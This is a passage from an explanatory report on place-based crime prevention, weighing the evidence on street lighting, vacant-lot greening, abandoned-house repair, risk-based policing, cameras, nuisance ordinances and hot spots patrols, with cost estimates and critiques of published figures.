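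| Newark | Records of violent crime matched to lamp posts, possibly with help from RTM |

None of these studies compared lights placed by a model with lights placed by a count of past crimes, so they cannot show whether the model works better than the count.

New York has since gained a tool for choosing sites, although its developers have not tested whether it reduces crime. Vital City's *Where darkness and crime overlap* combines nighttime satellite images of the city with data on violent crimes from 2022 to 2024. By default, it flags 500-meter squares that are darker than the median and have at least 16 crimes. Each square covers about 12 city blocks, so the tool could miss a dark side street near a bright avenue. Vital City recommends walking the area with residents to find the spots that need light.

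### What happened when British councils turned lights off

Many British councils have dimmed their street lights or switched them off for part of the night to save money and energy. In 2015, Rebecca Steinbach and colleagues found no clear relationship between these changes and crime across England and Wales. *Does darkness increase the risk of certain types of crime?* points out that only 62 of 174 local authorities supplied data, and that these may have been the ones least worried about what the study would find. The crime records also lacked the time of each offense, so the researchers could not separate nighttime crimes from daytime ones.

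A later study of Reading and nearby areas found that thefts from vehicles fell on streets where the lights went off at midnight but rose on streets close by. Thieves may avoid streets where it is too dark to see into cars, since a flashlight would attract attention. When councils replaced yellow lamps with white ones, nighttime crime fell by 14 percent on those streets and rose by 13 percent on adjacent ones. If each group of streets started with 100 crimes, the total would fall from 200 to 199.

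*Street Light Outages, Public Safety and Crime Displacement*, by Chalfin, Kaplan and LaForest, found a similar pattern across nearly 300,000 outages in Chicago. Outdoor crime at night changed very little on the dark streets but appeared to increase on streets nearby. People may avoid a dark street, and offenders may follow them to a brighter one. Fixing a broken light may therefore reduce crime on its own street less than the risk values in the Chicago burglary model seem to suggest.

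The British and New York results can both be right. A street with few people on it after midnight has few potential victims, so turning off its lamps may do little harm. New York's light towers stood in high-crime developments and were on all night, including the busy evening hours. *Does darkness increase the risk of certain types of crime?* notes that each tower was 17 to 120 times as bright as the existing lights, a much bigger change than dimming a lamp. New York also lit whole developments, which left less darkness nearby than changing the lights on a single street would.

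On the hypothetical block, repairing the two broken streetlights might therefore encourage people to walk from the bus stop again, but it might also draw some crime from the next street. The city should also check the lights on the surrounding streets and repair any that are out.

### Brightness, glare and cost

The towers that produced New York's best evidence were unpleasant to live beside. Vital City's *What Well-Lit Streets Should Feel Like*, by a team of lighting designers and urban planners, reports 491 foot-candles of light directly under a tower, about 250 times the recommended level. A foot-candle is the light one candle casts on a surface a foot away. Light spilled into apartments, where it could disturb sleep, and the diesel generators were noisy.

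Very bright lamps can also make it harder to see, because the eye struggles to adjust between bright and dark patches. At one development with towers, the light averaged 44 foot-candles but measured 1.3 at the darkest point, a ratio of 34 to 1. The designers recommend no more than 4 to 1. On one street in Queens, blocking the glare from a lamp revealed a pedestrian it had hidden.

A city can light its streets more evenly without using more light. In the designers' example, a few powerful lamps give an average of 3.2 foot-candles but leave some spots with only 0.1. Twice as many lamps at half the power give the same average but raise the darkest spot to 1.0. The designers also recommend shields to keep light out of bedrooms, and warm light with a color temperature of 3,000 kelvins or less.

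Softer, more even light is good for comfort and visibility, but nobody has tested whether it prevents as much crime as brighter light. Philadelphia residents have complained that the new lights are too bright, and local leaders in Newark acknowledged that LEDs can make a street feel colder and less welcoming. Testing a few lamps on a block first would let residents object before the city buys hundreds.

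Renting and running the New York towers cost about $5 million for six months, or $129,000 per development. Chalfin and colleagues estimated that permanent lights would cost $3 million to $4 million per development, plus $15,000 a year for electricity. They put the annual benefit at $770,000 and the annual cost at $200,000, a ratio of about 4 to 1. But spreading the cost over ten years, as they say they did, would make it at least $315,000 a year and reduce the ratio to roughly 2 to 1. The lights would have to last about 20 years to bring the annual cost down to $200,000. They also assume that permanent lights would prevent as much crime as the towers.

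A single street light is much cheaper. Vital City estimates that one in New York costs about $10,000 to install and $400 a year to maintain, and lasts 10 to 20 years. That comes to between $900 and $1,400 a year before electricity. The New York researchers valued preventing an unarmed robbery at about $45,000, based on a survey of what people would pay. At that value, 32 lamps costing $1,400 a year each would cover their cost if together they prevented one such robbery a year. On streets without robberies, they would need another justification, such as fewer road accidents.

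The cheapest option may be to reorder work a city has already funded. Newark and Philadelphia were going to replace their lamps anyway, so starting with the more dangerous streets required little more than crime data and a different crew schedule.

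## Repairing vacant land and abandoned houses

Even with new lamps, the invented block would still have an overgrown lot and an empty house. Researchers in Philadelphia have tested repairs to both kinds of property in randomized trials, and in both cases gun assaults fell relative to untreated places. For vacant land, though, the citywide reduction was much smaller than the 29 percent the trial is known for.

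### How neglected property can feed violence

*Citywide cluster randomized trial to restore blighted vacant land* (Branas, South and colleagues, 2018) included ethnographic observation of how people used vacant property in two small areas of Philadelphia. Drug sellers preferred to stand in front of vacant property, because people in occupied houses might call the police. When a household objected, the sellers moved down the block to the next empty lot. Overgrown lots also hid people injecting drugs and gave sellers a way out during police raids. Some blocks that mixed homes with vacant properties earned the drug bosses who controlled them $5,000 a week in rent, and over seven years the ethnographers recorded more than a dozen gun battles for control of such areas.

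Police and residents often said people hid illegal guns in the lots, but young people in the poorer of the two areas disagreed. They said a gun was too valuable to leave under weeds, where a drug user might find it. The ethnographers saw guns hidden in apartments and cars. Sellers often parked these cars in front of a vacant lot, where they could watch them. Clearing the weeds may therefore uncover few guns. It could still help if neighbors start using the space and sellers no longer have a stretch of street to themselves.

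Vacancy also seems to increase violence in places that had less of it before. *Place-Based Approaches to Reducing Violent Crime Hot Spots*, a review by MacDonald, Knorre and colleagues (2024), describes a Pittsburgh study of homes that became vacant after foreclosure. Violent crime within 250 feet of these homes rose by 19 percent compared with the area just beyond that distance, and the effect faded after somebody moved in.

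### What the treatment involves

Contractors clear the trash, level the ground, spray on grass seed and plant a few trees. They then put up a wooden fence about a meter high, with gaps so residents can walk in. The fence discourages dumping and shows that somebody looks after the lot. According to Penn IUR (2024), the University of Pennsylvania's urban research institute, crews return twice a month from April to October to clean, weed and mow.

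The Pennsylvania Horticultural Society, a nonprofit, began treating vacant lots in one neighborhood in 1996 and has since treated more than 12,000. DuChene (2026) reported in *Urban Gardener, Crime Fighter* that the work is still expanding, with support from Pew.

Work can go ahead even if the owner can't be found. When a private lot violates the city's upkeep rules, the owner has ten days to respond. If the owner agrees or doesn't answer, the city can authorize the society to enter the lot.

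### The Philadelphia land trial

The researchers randomly selected 541 of 34,149 eligible lots and grouped them into 110 clusters. They randomly assigned each cluster to full greening, to a clean-up with regular mowing, or to no treatment. Crews did the initial work in April and May 2013. The researchers compared police records for the 18 months before and after, and interviewed 445 people who lived nearby.

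These are the changes around lots that received either treatment, compared with untreated lots:

| Crime | All neighborhoods, as assigned | Below the poverty line, as assigned | All neighborhoods, adjusted | Below the poverty line, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | −3.1% | −4.7% | −8.7% | −13.3% |
| Gun assaults | −4.5% | −10.3% | −12.3% | −29.1% |
| Burglary | −3.9% | −7.9% | −10.7% | −21.9% |
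| Robbery and theft | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Drug offenses | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

The "as assigned" figures compare lots by the treatment they were supposed to get. But some treated lots deteriorated again and some untreated ones improved, which makes the treatment look weaker than it was. The adjusted figures are meant to correct for this. Suppose 80 percent of treated lots and 44 percent of untreated lots were in good condition afterward. The 4.5 percent drop in gun assaults would then come from a difference of only 36 percentage points in the share of lots in good condition, and the effect of changing a lot's condition would be a drop of 4.5 / 0.36, or 12.5 percent. The two shares are invented, but the published results imply a gap of about that size if the adjustment worked this simply.

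The 29.1 percent figure is an adjusted estimate for greening and clean-up combined, and it applies only to neighborhoods below the poverty line, not to a whole city. For greening alone, the adjusted reduction in those neighborhoods was 17.4 percent. The effect may well be larger in poor neighborhoods, since the confidence interval for the 29.1 percent figure runs from 18.5 to 39.7 percent.

The trial's press release, Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *How to Reduce Crime and Gun Violence and Stabilize Neighborhoods*, led with the 29 percent figure. Branas and colleagues used that figure to suggest that treating lots across Philadelphia could prevent over 350 shootings a year, which implies a total of about 1,200. The same calculation using the results for all neighborhoods gives about 54 fewer shootings a year when lots are analyzed as assigned, or about 150 after adjustment.

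Most of the robberies on the invented block happened beside the lot. Clearing the lot would remove a hiding place, but the trial found no clear effect on robbery, so it gives little reason to expect a large drop in phone robberies.

The effect on drug offenses is less certain. CrimeSolutions' *Pennsylvania Horticultural Society's Vacant Lot Greening Program*, a US Justice Department review, summarizes a 2021 reanalysis of the same trial, which followed the lots for two years. Drug offenses fell by 20.8 percent in the reanalysis, while robbery again did not change significantly. Another analysis of the trial did not find this drop in drug offenses, so a city shouldn't count on it.

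### Whether mowing is enough

*Effect of Remediating Blighted Vacant Land on Shootings* (Moyer, MacDonald and colleagues, 2019) used the same trial to study shootings that injured or killed someone. Greening reduced them by 6.8 percent (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.6), and the clean-up with mowing reduced them by 9.2 percent (4.8 to 13.2). The intervals overlap too much to conclude that the clean-up with mowing works better, but there is no sign that the grass, trees and fence prevented additional shootings.

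Greened lots may have other benefits. Near them, 57.8 percent fewer residents reported staying in because of safety concerns, and 75.7 percent more reported relaxing or socializing outside, though both estimates are very uncertain. When Branas and colleagues combined greened lots with lots that crews had only cleaned and mown, the changes were smaller and no longer statistically significant. Lots that are only cleaned and mown may be just as safe as greened ones but less pleasant to sit in.

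To test for displacement, Moyer and colleagues counted shootings within 300 meters of each cluster and in a ring from 300 to 600 meters away. Shootings in the outer ring did not change significantly. A drug seller who moved a few doors down would still be inside the 300-meter area, so such a move could not have produced the reduction.

### Repairing abandoned houses

Cleanup alone was not enough to reduce gun violence around abandoned houses. In *Effect of Abandoned Housing Interventions on Gun Violence*, South, MacDonald and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 63 clusters containing 258 abandoned houses in Philadelphia to one of three conditions. Some houses got working doors and windows, trash removal and weeding, others got only the trash removal and weeding, and the rest got nothing. The neighborhoods were mostly Black, and many households had low incomes.

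Gun violence rose in all three groups during the study, which ran into the summer of 2020, but it rose least around the fully repaired houses. Gun assaults were 13.1 percent lower there than around the untreated houses (interval 3.0 to 21.3), and weapons violations were 8.4 percent lower. Shootings were 7.0 percent lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Trash removal and weeding alone made no clear difference to gun violence.

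Neither treatment had a significant effect on drug dealing, drug use or public drunkenness. Residents also did not report feeling safer or spending more time outside, although the researchers reinterviewed only 172 of the original 301 people. If repairs reduce gun assaults, they may do so more by keeping people out of the houses than by bringing neighbors onto the street.

A later analysis of photographs, which MacDonald and colleagues describe in their review, fits that explanation. Both treatments reduced trash and weeds, but only the full repair reduced broken windows, boarded doors and other disrepair. Gun violence fell where disrepair decreased, but the evidence linking it to trash and weeds was mixed.

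The trial was small, with only 93 houses in the full-repair group. The groups also differed somewhat before the work began, which may explain part of the effect. According to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Abandoned House Repairs Reduced Nearby Gun Violence*, crews returned to the repaired houses every two and a half months and had to replace stolen doors and windows at ten of them.

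Earlier estimates came from studies of a Philadelphia rule that required owners to fit working doors and windows and fined those who refused. Branas, Kondo and colleagues (2016), in *Urban Blight Remediation as a Cost-Beneficial Solution to Firearm Violence*, estimated that gun assaults fell by 39 percent around buildings whose owners complied. Kondo, Keene and colleagues (2015), in *A Difference-In-Differences Study of the Effects of a New Abandoned Building Remediation*, studied the same rule over the same period and found much smaller reductions in assaults, as well as increases in drug and property crime by some measures. MacDonald and colleagues report the 2015 study's estimate for gun assaults as 4 percent. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of ten, it is better to rely on the trial.

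### What it costs to prevent a shooting

Penn IUR puts the cost of greening a typical lot at $1,000 to $1,300, plus $150 a year for upkeep. The 2016 study by Branas and colleagues used higher figures, $1,597 and about $180. Repairing the doors and windows of an abandoned building cost $2,550, with about the same annual upkeep.

That study also estimated that every dollar spent on vacant lots returned $26 to taxpayers and $333 to society in the first year. The study was not a randomized trial, and the calculation seems to contain a mistake. Around treated lots, gun assaults fell by 4.5 a year per square mile. Dividing the estimated savings to society, $533,021 per lot, by 4.5 gives about $118,000 per assault. The same calculation for buildings gives almost the same figure, about $121,000. The estimate therefore appears to credit each lot with the reduction across a whole square mile, which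 can contain many treated lots.

The $333 return is not credible, though the true return may still be good. If the figure were correct, repairing the 4,436 lots in the study would have prevented about 20,000 gun assaults a year. The areas around the lots had about 98 gun assaults per square mile a year. Even if all of Philadelphia's roughly 135 square miles had been that violent, the city would have had only about 13,000.

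MacDonald's *Place-Based Experiments to Remediate Blighted Vacant Land and Reduce Shootings* gives a more useful number, about $15,000 per shooting prevented. A hypothetical example produces a similar result. Suppose a city greens five neighboring lots at $1,300 each and maintains them for five years at $150 per lot per year, for a total of $10,250. Suppose also that there are two shootings a year within 300 meters, roughly twice Philadelphia's average for an area that size, and that greening prevents 6.8 percent of them for all five years. The city would then prevent 0.68 shootings, at a cost of about $15,000 per shooting.

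The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cost per shooting prevented |
|---|---|
| None | $15,000 |
| Greening prevents only 2.7 percent of shootings | $38,000 |
| Greening prevents 10.6 percent | $9,700 |
| Four shootings a year nearby | $7,500 |
| One shooting every two years nearby | $60,000 |

The last two rows support using a crime map, because the same work costs eight times as much per shooting prevented in the quieter place. This assumes that greening prevents the same percentage of shootings everywhere. The trial can't establish that, because the researchers chose lots from across the city and did not focus on hot spots. MacDonald and colleagues found few studies of any kind of repair that focused on hot spots.

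The upkeep figure may also be too low. Winona Radio, a local news site, reports that Philadelphia's program costs $7 million a year. That is about $580 for each of 12,000 lots, although part of the money goes to clearing new lots.

### Results from other cities

Outside Philadelphia, most of the evidence comes from comparisons without random assignment, and the results vary widely. In the studies MacDonald and colleagues reviewed, robberies fell by about 4 percent and felony assaults by 5 percent around greened lots in Youngstown, Ohio. In Flint, Michigan, where neighborhood groups maintained the lots, serious assaults fell by 38 percent. In New Orleans, a program that cleared and mowed 204 lots had no significant effect on emergency calls about violent crime. *Examining the effectiveness of place-based interventions to improve public health* describes an earlier greening study that found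 no significant fall in crime, although people felt safer near the greened lots.

A later randomized trial in New Orleans, Tulane University's *Healthy Neighborhoods Project*, tested whether greening lots and repairing buildings reduced youth and family violence. *Building a Culture of Health Through the Built Environment* (Theall, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) gives the survey results from 194 clusters. Residents near treated properties did not report significantly less violence. They did report a stronger sense of community where crews had treated both lots and buildings. Where crews had treated only lots, worry about violence fell, but the drop was just short of statistical significance.

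The sizes of these changes are hard to trust, because several of the published percentages lie outside their own confidence intervals. The pandemic and Hurricane Ida also disrupted the trial, and only 223 of the original 405 residents answered the final survey. The trial is weak evidence that greening fails, but it did not replicate Philadelphia's success.

*Community‐engaged crime prevention through environmental design* (Rupp, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) scored 505 street segments in Flint on how much improvement work residents and local organizations had done there. Violent crime fell faster on segments where they had done more. The work included repairs, neighborhood meetings and festivals, so the study can't separate the effect of mowing from the effect of neighbors getting to know each other. Residents may also have done more on streets that were already improving.

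Rupp and colleagues cite another study in which gun crime fell around properties that community groups mowed but not around properties professional crews mowed. Professional mowing did reduce shootings in Philadelphia, so resident involvement may be helpful but not essential.

Some cities demolish empty houses instead. MacDonald and colleagues report that gun assaults fell by 11 percent in the parts of Detroit with the most demolitions, while a Kansas City study found no effect but was too small to detect a modest one. In Saginaw, Michigan, violent crime fell by 7 percent after a demolition and returned to its old level after four months. Demolition also leaves a vacant lot that needs mowing.

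Cities can also try to prevent abandonment. Philadelphia gives low-income owners up to $20,000 to repair roofs, plumbing, heating and wiring. Crime was about 22 percent lower on blocks where a home had been through the program than on blocks where owners were still waiting, though the comparison was not randomized.

### When nobody comes back to mow

No trial has randomly assigned some lots to keep receiving upkeep and others to stop. The closest evidence comes from a Philadelphia neighborhood with very high rates of opioid overdose, where the city cleaned vacant lots once and did not maintain them. *Neighborhood Environmental Interventions and Opioid Overdose Rates* (South, Seeburger and colleagues, 2026) compared blocks before and after 855 of these clean-ups between 2019 and 2021. Nonfatal overdoses rose by 11.7 percent, while fatal overdoses did not change significantly.

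The researchers suggest that the lots quickly became overgrown again, or a clean lot was a more comfortable place to use drugs. Only the first explanation supports more mowing. The study was not randomized and did not measure violence, so it doesn't show that a single clean-up increases crime.

Sealing abandoned houses with plywood had better results in the same neighborhood. Fatal overdoses fell by 17.6 percent and nonfatal ones by 11.5 percent. Local advisers to the study thought people had moved their drug use elsewhere, perhaps to places where somebody could call for help.

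Even a well-funded program can struggle to maintain the properties it treats. In the New Orleans trial, crews treated 296 properties but maintained only 135 of them for the full study. Earlier research on Philadelphia's regularly maintained lots found that reductions in gun violence lasted more than three and a half years.

In the five-lot example, stopping upkeep after the first year would save $3,000. But if the benefit also ended then, the city would have spent $7,250 to prevent 0.136 shootings, and the cost of each shooting prevented would rise from $15,000 to about $53,000.

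## Inspections, business checks and cameras

A city can mow a vacant lot itself, but the owner is usually best placed to fix a rowdy shop or a neglected apartment building. Cities try to influence owners through inspections, visits and warning letters, and they watch some places with cameras. Like street lighting, these measures act on a place, but they can also lead to a fine, an eviction or an arrest.

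### A test in five cities

*A Multi-Jurisdictional Test of Risk Terrain Modeling* (Kennedy, Caplan and Piza, 2018) describes how police in five American cities used risk terrain modeling (RTM) to plan measures of this kind between 2012 and 2014. The researchers modeled one type of crime in each city, using features such as foreclosures, parks, bars and liquor stores. Each police department then picked some of the risky features and planned a response to them that lasted about three months.

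The researchers compared the target areas with similar areas in the same city, which they found by propensity score matching. This method uses each place's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to be chosen for treatment, then matches treated places with untreated ones that had a similar chance. Like any matching method, it can't correct for unrecorded differences.

In Newark, the model linked 11 features to gun violence, including restaurants, gas stations, abandoned properties and past drug arrests. According to *Micro Places*, a summary from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP), the police chose to focus on restaurants, food take-outs and gas stations. Every day, a team of three officers under a lieutenant visited these businesses in the target area, spoke to the manager on duty and collected a signature as proof of the visit.

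Gun violence fell by 35 percent relative to the control area, and there were slight signs that nearby areas benefited too. Some accounts credit the 35 percent figure to Newark's later collaborative. The visits may have prompted managers to watch their customers more closely. But officers who visit a gas station every day are also patrolling it, so we can't tell from this result whether a city employee without a uniform would have done as well.

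In Colorado Springs, police combined inspections and clean-ups with enforcement, and vehicle theft fell by 33 percent. Robbery fell by 42 percent in Glendale, Arizona, the largest reduction in the study. Kansas City's 12 percent reduction was small enough that it could be due to chance. Chicago has no result because its police did not record what they did in the target areas. Chicago is still relevant to cities considering the approach, because missing records may mean that a department is doing little of the work.

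The study evaluated each city's response as a package, so it is unclear how much of the drop in Colorado Springs came from clean-ups and how much from enforcement. Kennedy and his coauthors describe their aim as measuring the effect of sending police patrols to high-risk areas, so their results are better evidence for police acting on a risk map than for repairs alone. Kennedy and Caplan were also testing their own method, using software from their own research center.

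### Kansas City's second attempt

Kansas City tried again in March 2019, this time for a full year. The Kansas City Police Department's *Violent Crime Reduction and Prevention with Risk-Based Policing in Kansas City, Missouri* (2021) describes a program in which officers were to reduce the risks at a place before resorting to enforcement. Division commanders received maps that combined the places RTM rated riskiest with chronic hot spots of violence, and chose 13 target areas they thought they could handle. For each area, officers got one page with a map, a ranked list of risky features and the times when violence peaked.

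At one intersection, the page would have shown a liquor store, vacant properties and a bus stop. Police believed that robberies and shootings there resulted from drug sales at the stop, which were connected to a nearby cell phone store. They asked the transit authority about the stop, and the authority removed it after checking that passengers had other stops nearby. The fire marshal later closed the phone store for code violations. The police department reports that loitering and open drug sales fell immediately.

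Measures that make a street safer without arrests can still leave some people worse off. Removing the bus stop gave some passengers a longer walk, and the owner of the phone store lost a business.

These are the department's counts of homicides, aggravated assaults and armed robberies:

| Area | Year before | Program year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target areas | 696 | 531 | −23.7% |
| Within 500 feet of target areas | 297 | 286 | −3.7% |
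| Comparison areas | 180 | 178 | −1.1% |

CrimeSolutions' *Risk-Based Policing Initiative (Kansas City, Missouri)* reports 22.6 percent fewer violent crimes, or about 157 fewer, than expected from the comparison areas, and rates the program "Promising." If the crimes occurred independently, counts this size would be compatible with a true reduction of about 2 to 39 percent.

The choice of areas is a bigger worry. Commanders picked the target areas instead of drawing them at random, and those areas had about 142 violent crimes per square mile in the year before the program, while the comparison areas had 53. Some of the drop may be the usual improvement after an unusually bad year, and we can't tell how much by looking at comparison areas that started out much calmer.

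Results also varied considerably within the city. The Central division, which includes the intersection with the phone store, had 71 fewer violent crimes in its target areas, a drop of 43 percent. In the Metro division, the target areas improved by 9.0 percent and the comparison area by 6.8 percent. The department calls that difference statistically significant, which is hard to believe because two fewer crimes in Metro's comparison area would have reversed it.

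The finding about enforcement may be more useful to other cities. Arrests and citations that began with an officer's own decision, such as a traffic or pedestrian stop, fell by 57.9 percent in the target areas. That figure excludes arrests that followed a 911 call, and the department calls the analysis informal. *Data-Informed and Place-Based Violent Crime Prevention* (2021), the published evaluation, also reports a significant fall. Officers may have been making fewer stops across the whole city. Even so, a surge in stops and citations can't explain the drop in violence, though police presence may explain part of it because the program included directed patrols.

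The department spent almost nothing extra because it paid no overtime and created no new squads. But it had trouble getting other city agencies to act on what it found, and supervisors sometimes had to remind officers to focus on prevention instead of enforcement. The program stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and the protests after George Floyd's death. The Kansas City Police Department (2024) later planned to use Data-Informed Community Engagement, the method from Newark, alongside data-driven deployment of officers and focused deterrence, which pairs warnings with offers of help for people involved in violence.

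### What cameras add

*Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* (Piza, 2026) reviews the evidence on closed-circuit television (CCTV). On average, crime fell by about 13 percent where cities installed cameras, compared with similar areas without them. The cameras had no significant effect on violent crime.

Camera schemes in which staff monitored live video reduced crime by about 15 percent, while schemes without live monitoring had no significant effect. Schemes that combined cameras with other measures, such as directed patrols or better street lighting, had the largest reduction, about 34 percent. But lighting and patrols can reduce crime by themselves, so a city can't assume the cameras caused the extra reduction.

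Newer studies fit this pattern. Of 12 evaluations published after 2019, six found significant reductions in crime, and four of those six covered programs that combined cameras with other measures. In two of the 12, the only addition was another surveillance technology, either license plate readers or gunshot detectors, and crime did not fall significantly in either. If the city can pay for either a camera on the invented block or clearing the lot where most of the robberies happen, the camera is a doubtful buy. Clearing the lot would remove the weeds even if it didn't stop the robberies.

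Cameras can also lead to more enforcement. In Newark, when camera operators spotted a crime in progress, police took enforcement action on the scene 33.1 percent of the time, compared with 17.0 percent for calls from the public. The difference was not significant for violent crimes. In other places, too, cameras have had an inconsistent effect on catching offenders, mostly limited to minor offenses. Residents who ask for a camera because of shootings may therefore find that it mainly leads to enforcement for lesser offenses.

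The evidence for license plate readers is weaker. Patrols that carry them deter no more crime than ordinary patrols. At one large police agency, detectives documented using the readers in 5 to 7 percent of eligible investigations, and the readers helped to solve about 19 percent of those cases, or roughly one in a hundred of all eligible investigations.

The results are more encouraging for centers where staff combine camera feeds, license plate readers and crime forecasts to direct officers in real time. When Chicago opened such centers, serious crimes fell by about 3 to 17 percent, depending on the type of crime. However, these centers are a policing measure, and the evidence comes from only a few cities.

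### When a call for help counts against the tenant

A property owner can change the locks, hire a guard or refuse to renew a lease, but a patrol officer can't. Many cities press owners to use these powers through nuisance ordinances, which penalize them when police have to come to a property too often. *Nuisance Ordinances and Domestic Violence* (Kroeger and La Mattina, 2024) describes a typical case in which three emergency calls about crime within a year bring the landlord a $1,000 fine. The landlord then has ten days to solve the problem or face a larger fine.

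Suppose a tenant's former partner keeps coming to her apartment and attacking her, and she calls the police each time. The landlord can do little about the former partner but can evict the tenant, which will end the calls from that address. The ordinance has then punished the person who needed help, even though it never mentions tenants.

Desmond and Valdez found that this happened often in Milwaukee. In *Unpolicing the Urban Poor*, they examined every nuisance citation the city issued over two years and traced nearly a third to domestic violence. According to Kroeger and La Mattina's summary of the study, more than 80 percent of the owners in those cases evicted the tenant or threatened to. Properties in Black neighborhoods also received a disproportionate share of the citations. In Ohio, *Treating Neighbors as Nuisances* (2018) found that cities applied such laws to people having a mental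 health crisis, seeking help for an overdose, or playing basketball.

Tenants who know about a nuisance ordinance may stop calling the police. *Silenced* (Golestani, 2022) compared survey answers from 40 large metropolitan areas before and after cities adopted these ordinances. Assault victims became 13 percent less likely to report an attack that happened in their home, and the drop was largest among renters. The survey showed no significant change in the number of crime victims. In California, calls for help with domestic violence fell by about 12 percent.

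A city that relies on police records could mistake this drop in reporting for a drop in assaults. If victims in a neighborhood used to report 50 assaults in the home each year, a 13 percent fall in reporting would leave 43 or 44 on record, even if just as many attacks took place.

Researchers disagree about whether the ordinances increase or reduce killings by intimate partners. Golestani found that these killings rose after cities adopted the ordinances, particularly killings of men. Kroeger and La Mattina studied 167 Ohio cities from 2000 to 2016 and found that they fell, mainly because fewer women were killed. They suggest that the laws might deter abusers by making the consequences of being reported worse, or might break up relationships that would have turned deadly.

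The two studies cover different periods and different laws. Kroeger and La Mattina looked only at ordinances triggered by crime. They argue that most of the ordinances in Golestani's study were aimed at problems such as noise and parties, but Golestani describes most of them as covering offenses such as assault. It isn't safe to conclude that nuisance laws either cause or prevent these killings. The evidence on evictions is more consistent. Kroeger and La Mattina's earlier work found that the Ohio laws increased evictions, and RAND's *California Just Banned 'Crime-Free' Housing. Here's Why Other States Should Too* (2024) cites a 16 percent increase in eviction filings.

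"Crime-free" housing policies have a similar problem. They encourage landlords to evict tenants who have had contact with the criminal justice system. *Analyzing the Effect of Crime-Free Housing Policies on Completed Evictions* estimates that these policies raised evictions by 24.9 percent in the California areas it studied. RAND's *Crime-Free Housing Policies Increase Evictions in Minority and Low-Income Neighborhoods* (2023) reports no meaningful evidence that the policies reduced crime.

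Tenants can also suffer when a city is too lenient with landlords, and some residents want more enforcement. In Milwaukee, a community group called Common Ground campaigned in 2026 for the police to use the nuisance ordinance more, after finding that nuisance letters fell from 150 in 2018 to 46 in 2025. The police agreed, according to *Police Chief Promises to Focus More on Nuisance Properties, Landlords* (Jannene, 2026). Each month, district captains must now review every property with three or more calls and explain any decision not to act. Fines can reach $5,000, but officials said a warning letter is often enough. An owner's plan to fix the problem may include new lighting or fences.

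Milwaukee no longer counts calls about domestic violence or mental health. That removes the most obvious injustice, provided the police label the calls correctly. Golestani describes a case elsewhere in which a neighbor reported a man beating a woman, the dispatcher logged it as "boy/girl trouble," and the landlord received a nuisance notice. A safer rule would protect anyone who calls for help, whatever the reason. Federal law now provides some of this protection. The U.S. Code's *Right to report crime and emergencies from one's home* gives tenants, landlords and guests a right to seek police or emergency help, and applies to governments that receive certain federal development funds.

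Even if callers are protected, tenants can still lose their homes when a building is badly run. In September 2026, a Milwaukee tenant told a local television station that they had 30 minutes to leave an apartment after living there for nearly five years. In *Years of complaints uncovered after tenants forced from Milwaukee apartments*, Beiermeister and Wirtz (2026) found a long history of complaints and code enforcement at the buildings, but the enforcement had not kept the tenants in their homes.

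### How to classify a measure

The name of a measure is a poor guide to whether it is supportive or punitive. An "inspection", for example, can be a free safety check or the first step toward closing a building. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask who can be penalized, who pays, who is watched, and what happens if somebody refuses.

Suppose a rented house on the invented block has a broken front door and no working porch light, and the repairs would cost $2,000. The city could send an inspector with either a repair grant or the power to fine the owner.

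| Question | Inspection with a repair grant | Inspection backed by a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be penalized? | Nobody, if the inspector does not pass violations on for enforcement | The owner directly, and the tenants if the owner evicts them or raises the rent |
| Who pays? | The city | The owner at first, and perhaps the tenants later |
| Who is watched? | The inspector looks at the door and the light, with permission | The inspector looks for violations, and may also see how the tenants live |
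| What happens on refusal? | The house stays as it is and the city can offer the grant again | The owner owes a fine, which may grow |

The first inspection is supportive, while the second is punitive even if the owner makes the repair in time and never pays a fine, because the threat of a fine got the work done. A city that uses the punitive inspection against a negligent owner should make sure the tenants don't lose their homes as a result.

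Many programs mix support and punishment. If the city offers a repair grant but fines any owner who turns it down, the fine makes the program punitive, though much gentler than a fine with no money for the repair. A grant can also become punitive by accident. An inspector who comes to fix a door may find an illegal basement apartment, and if the city requires its staff to report such things, it could end up evicting the family who lives there. Before the first visit, the city should decide what the inspector must report, and tell the owner and the tenants.

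## How services and repairs compare with police patrols in reducing crime

The police in Kansas City and in the five-city test combined repairs with patrols, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. There is far more evidence on patrols alone than on any kind of repair, and most of the evidence on patrols points to a modest reduction in crime. Few studies compare patrols and repairs directly. In the largest of them, in Bogotá, neither had a clear effect by itself.

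### What patrols achieve

In an early randomized trial, police in Minneapolis raised patrol time to three hours a day at 55 hot spots. Sherman and Weisburd (1995) reported in *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* that calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. Observers saw about half as much disorder there as at the control hot spots.

*Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime?* (Braga and Weisburd, 2020) combined 60 tests of hot spots policing from 53 studies. On average, crime fell by 16 percent at the treated places relative to the control places.

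An older measure, Cohen's d, gives 8.1 percent for the same studies. It divides the difference between two groups by how much crime varies within them, so the result can change if an analyst counts crimes by month instead of by week. Abt and colleagues consider the 16 percent figure more credible.

That average covers many kinds of police work. According to Abt and his coauthors, hot spots policing reduces crime more when officers also try to solve the problem behind the crimes. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (2024), a review of 59 tests of police efforts against disorder, found that these efforts reduced crime overall, including in nearby areas. The largest reductions came from programs that worked with residents to change conditions at hot spots. In an earlier version of that review, aggressive enforcement against minor offenses did not significantly reduce crime.

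Much less is known about whether patrols are worth their cost. Only one of the 65 studies in an earlier review of hot spots policing included a formal cost-benefit assessment, according to a Campbell Collaboration summary (2024).

### Short patrols in Pittsburgh

In the Pittsburgh trial, police patrolled 36 small hot spots at a time, half of them chronic and half temporary. Fitzpatrick and colleagues divided each of the city's six police zones into halves with similar amounts of violent crime. Police received the hot spot locations for one half of each zone, switching halves every week. The halves without the extra patrols served as the comparison. The trial ran for a year, starting in November 2017.

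Officers spent an average of 35.5 minutes a day at each hot spot, using time between emergency calls. Treated hot spots had about 13 patrols a week, and comparison hot spots had about two.

The treated hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes, a reduction of 25.3 percent, which implies about 71 crimes with the extra patrols and 95 without them. Chronic hot spots accounted for 19 of the 24, and the neural network's temporary hot spots for the other five. Crime also fell slightly in the cells next to treated hot spots, so there was no sign that it had moved there.

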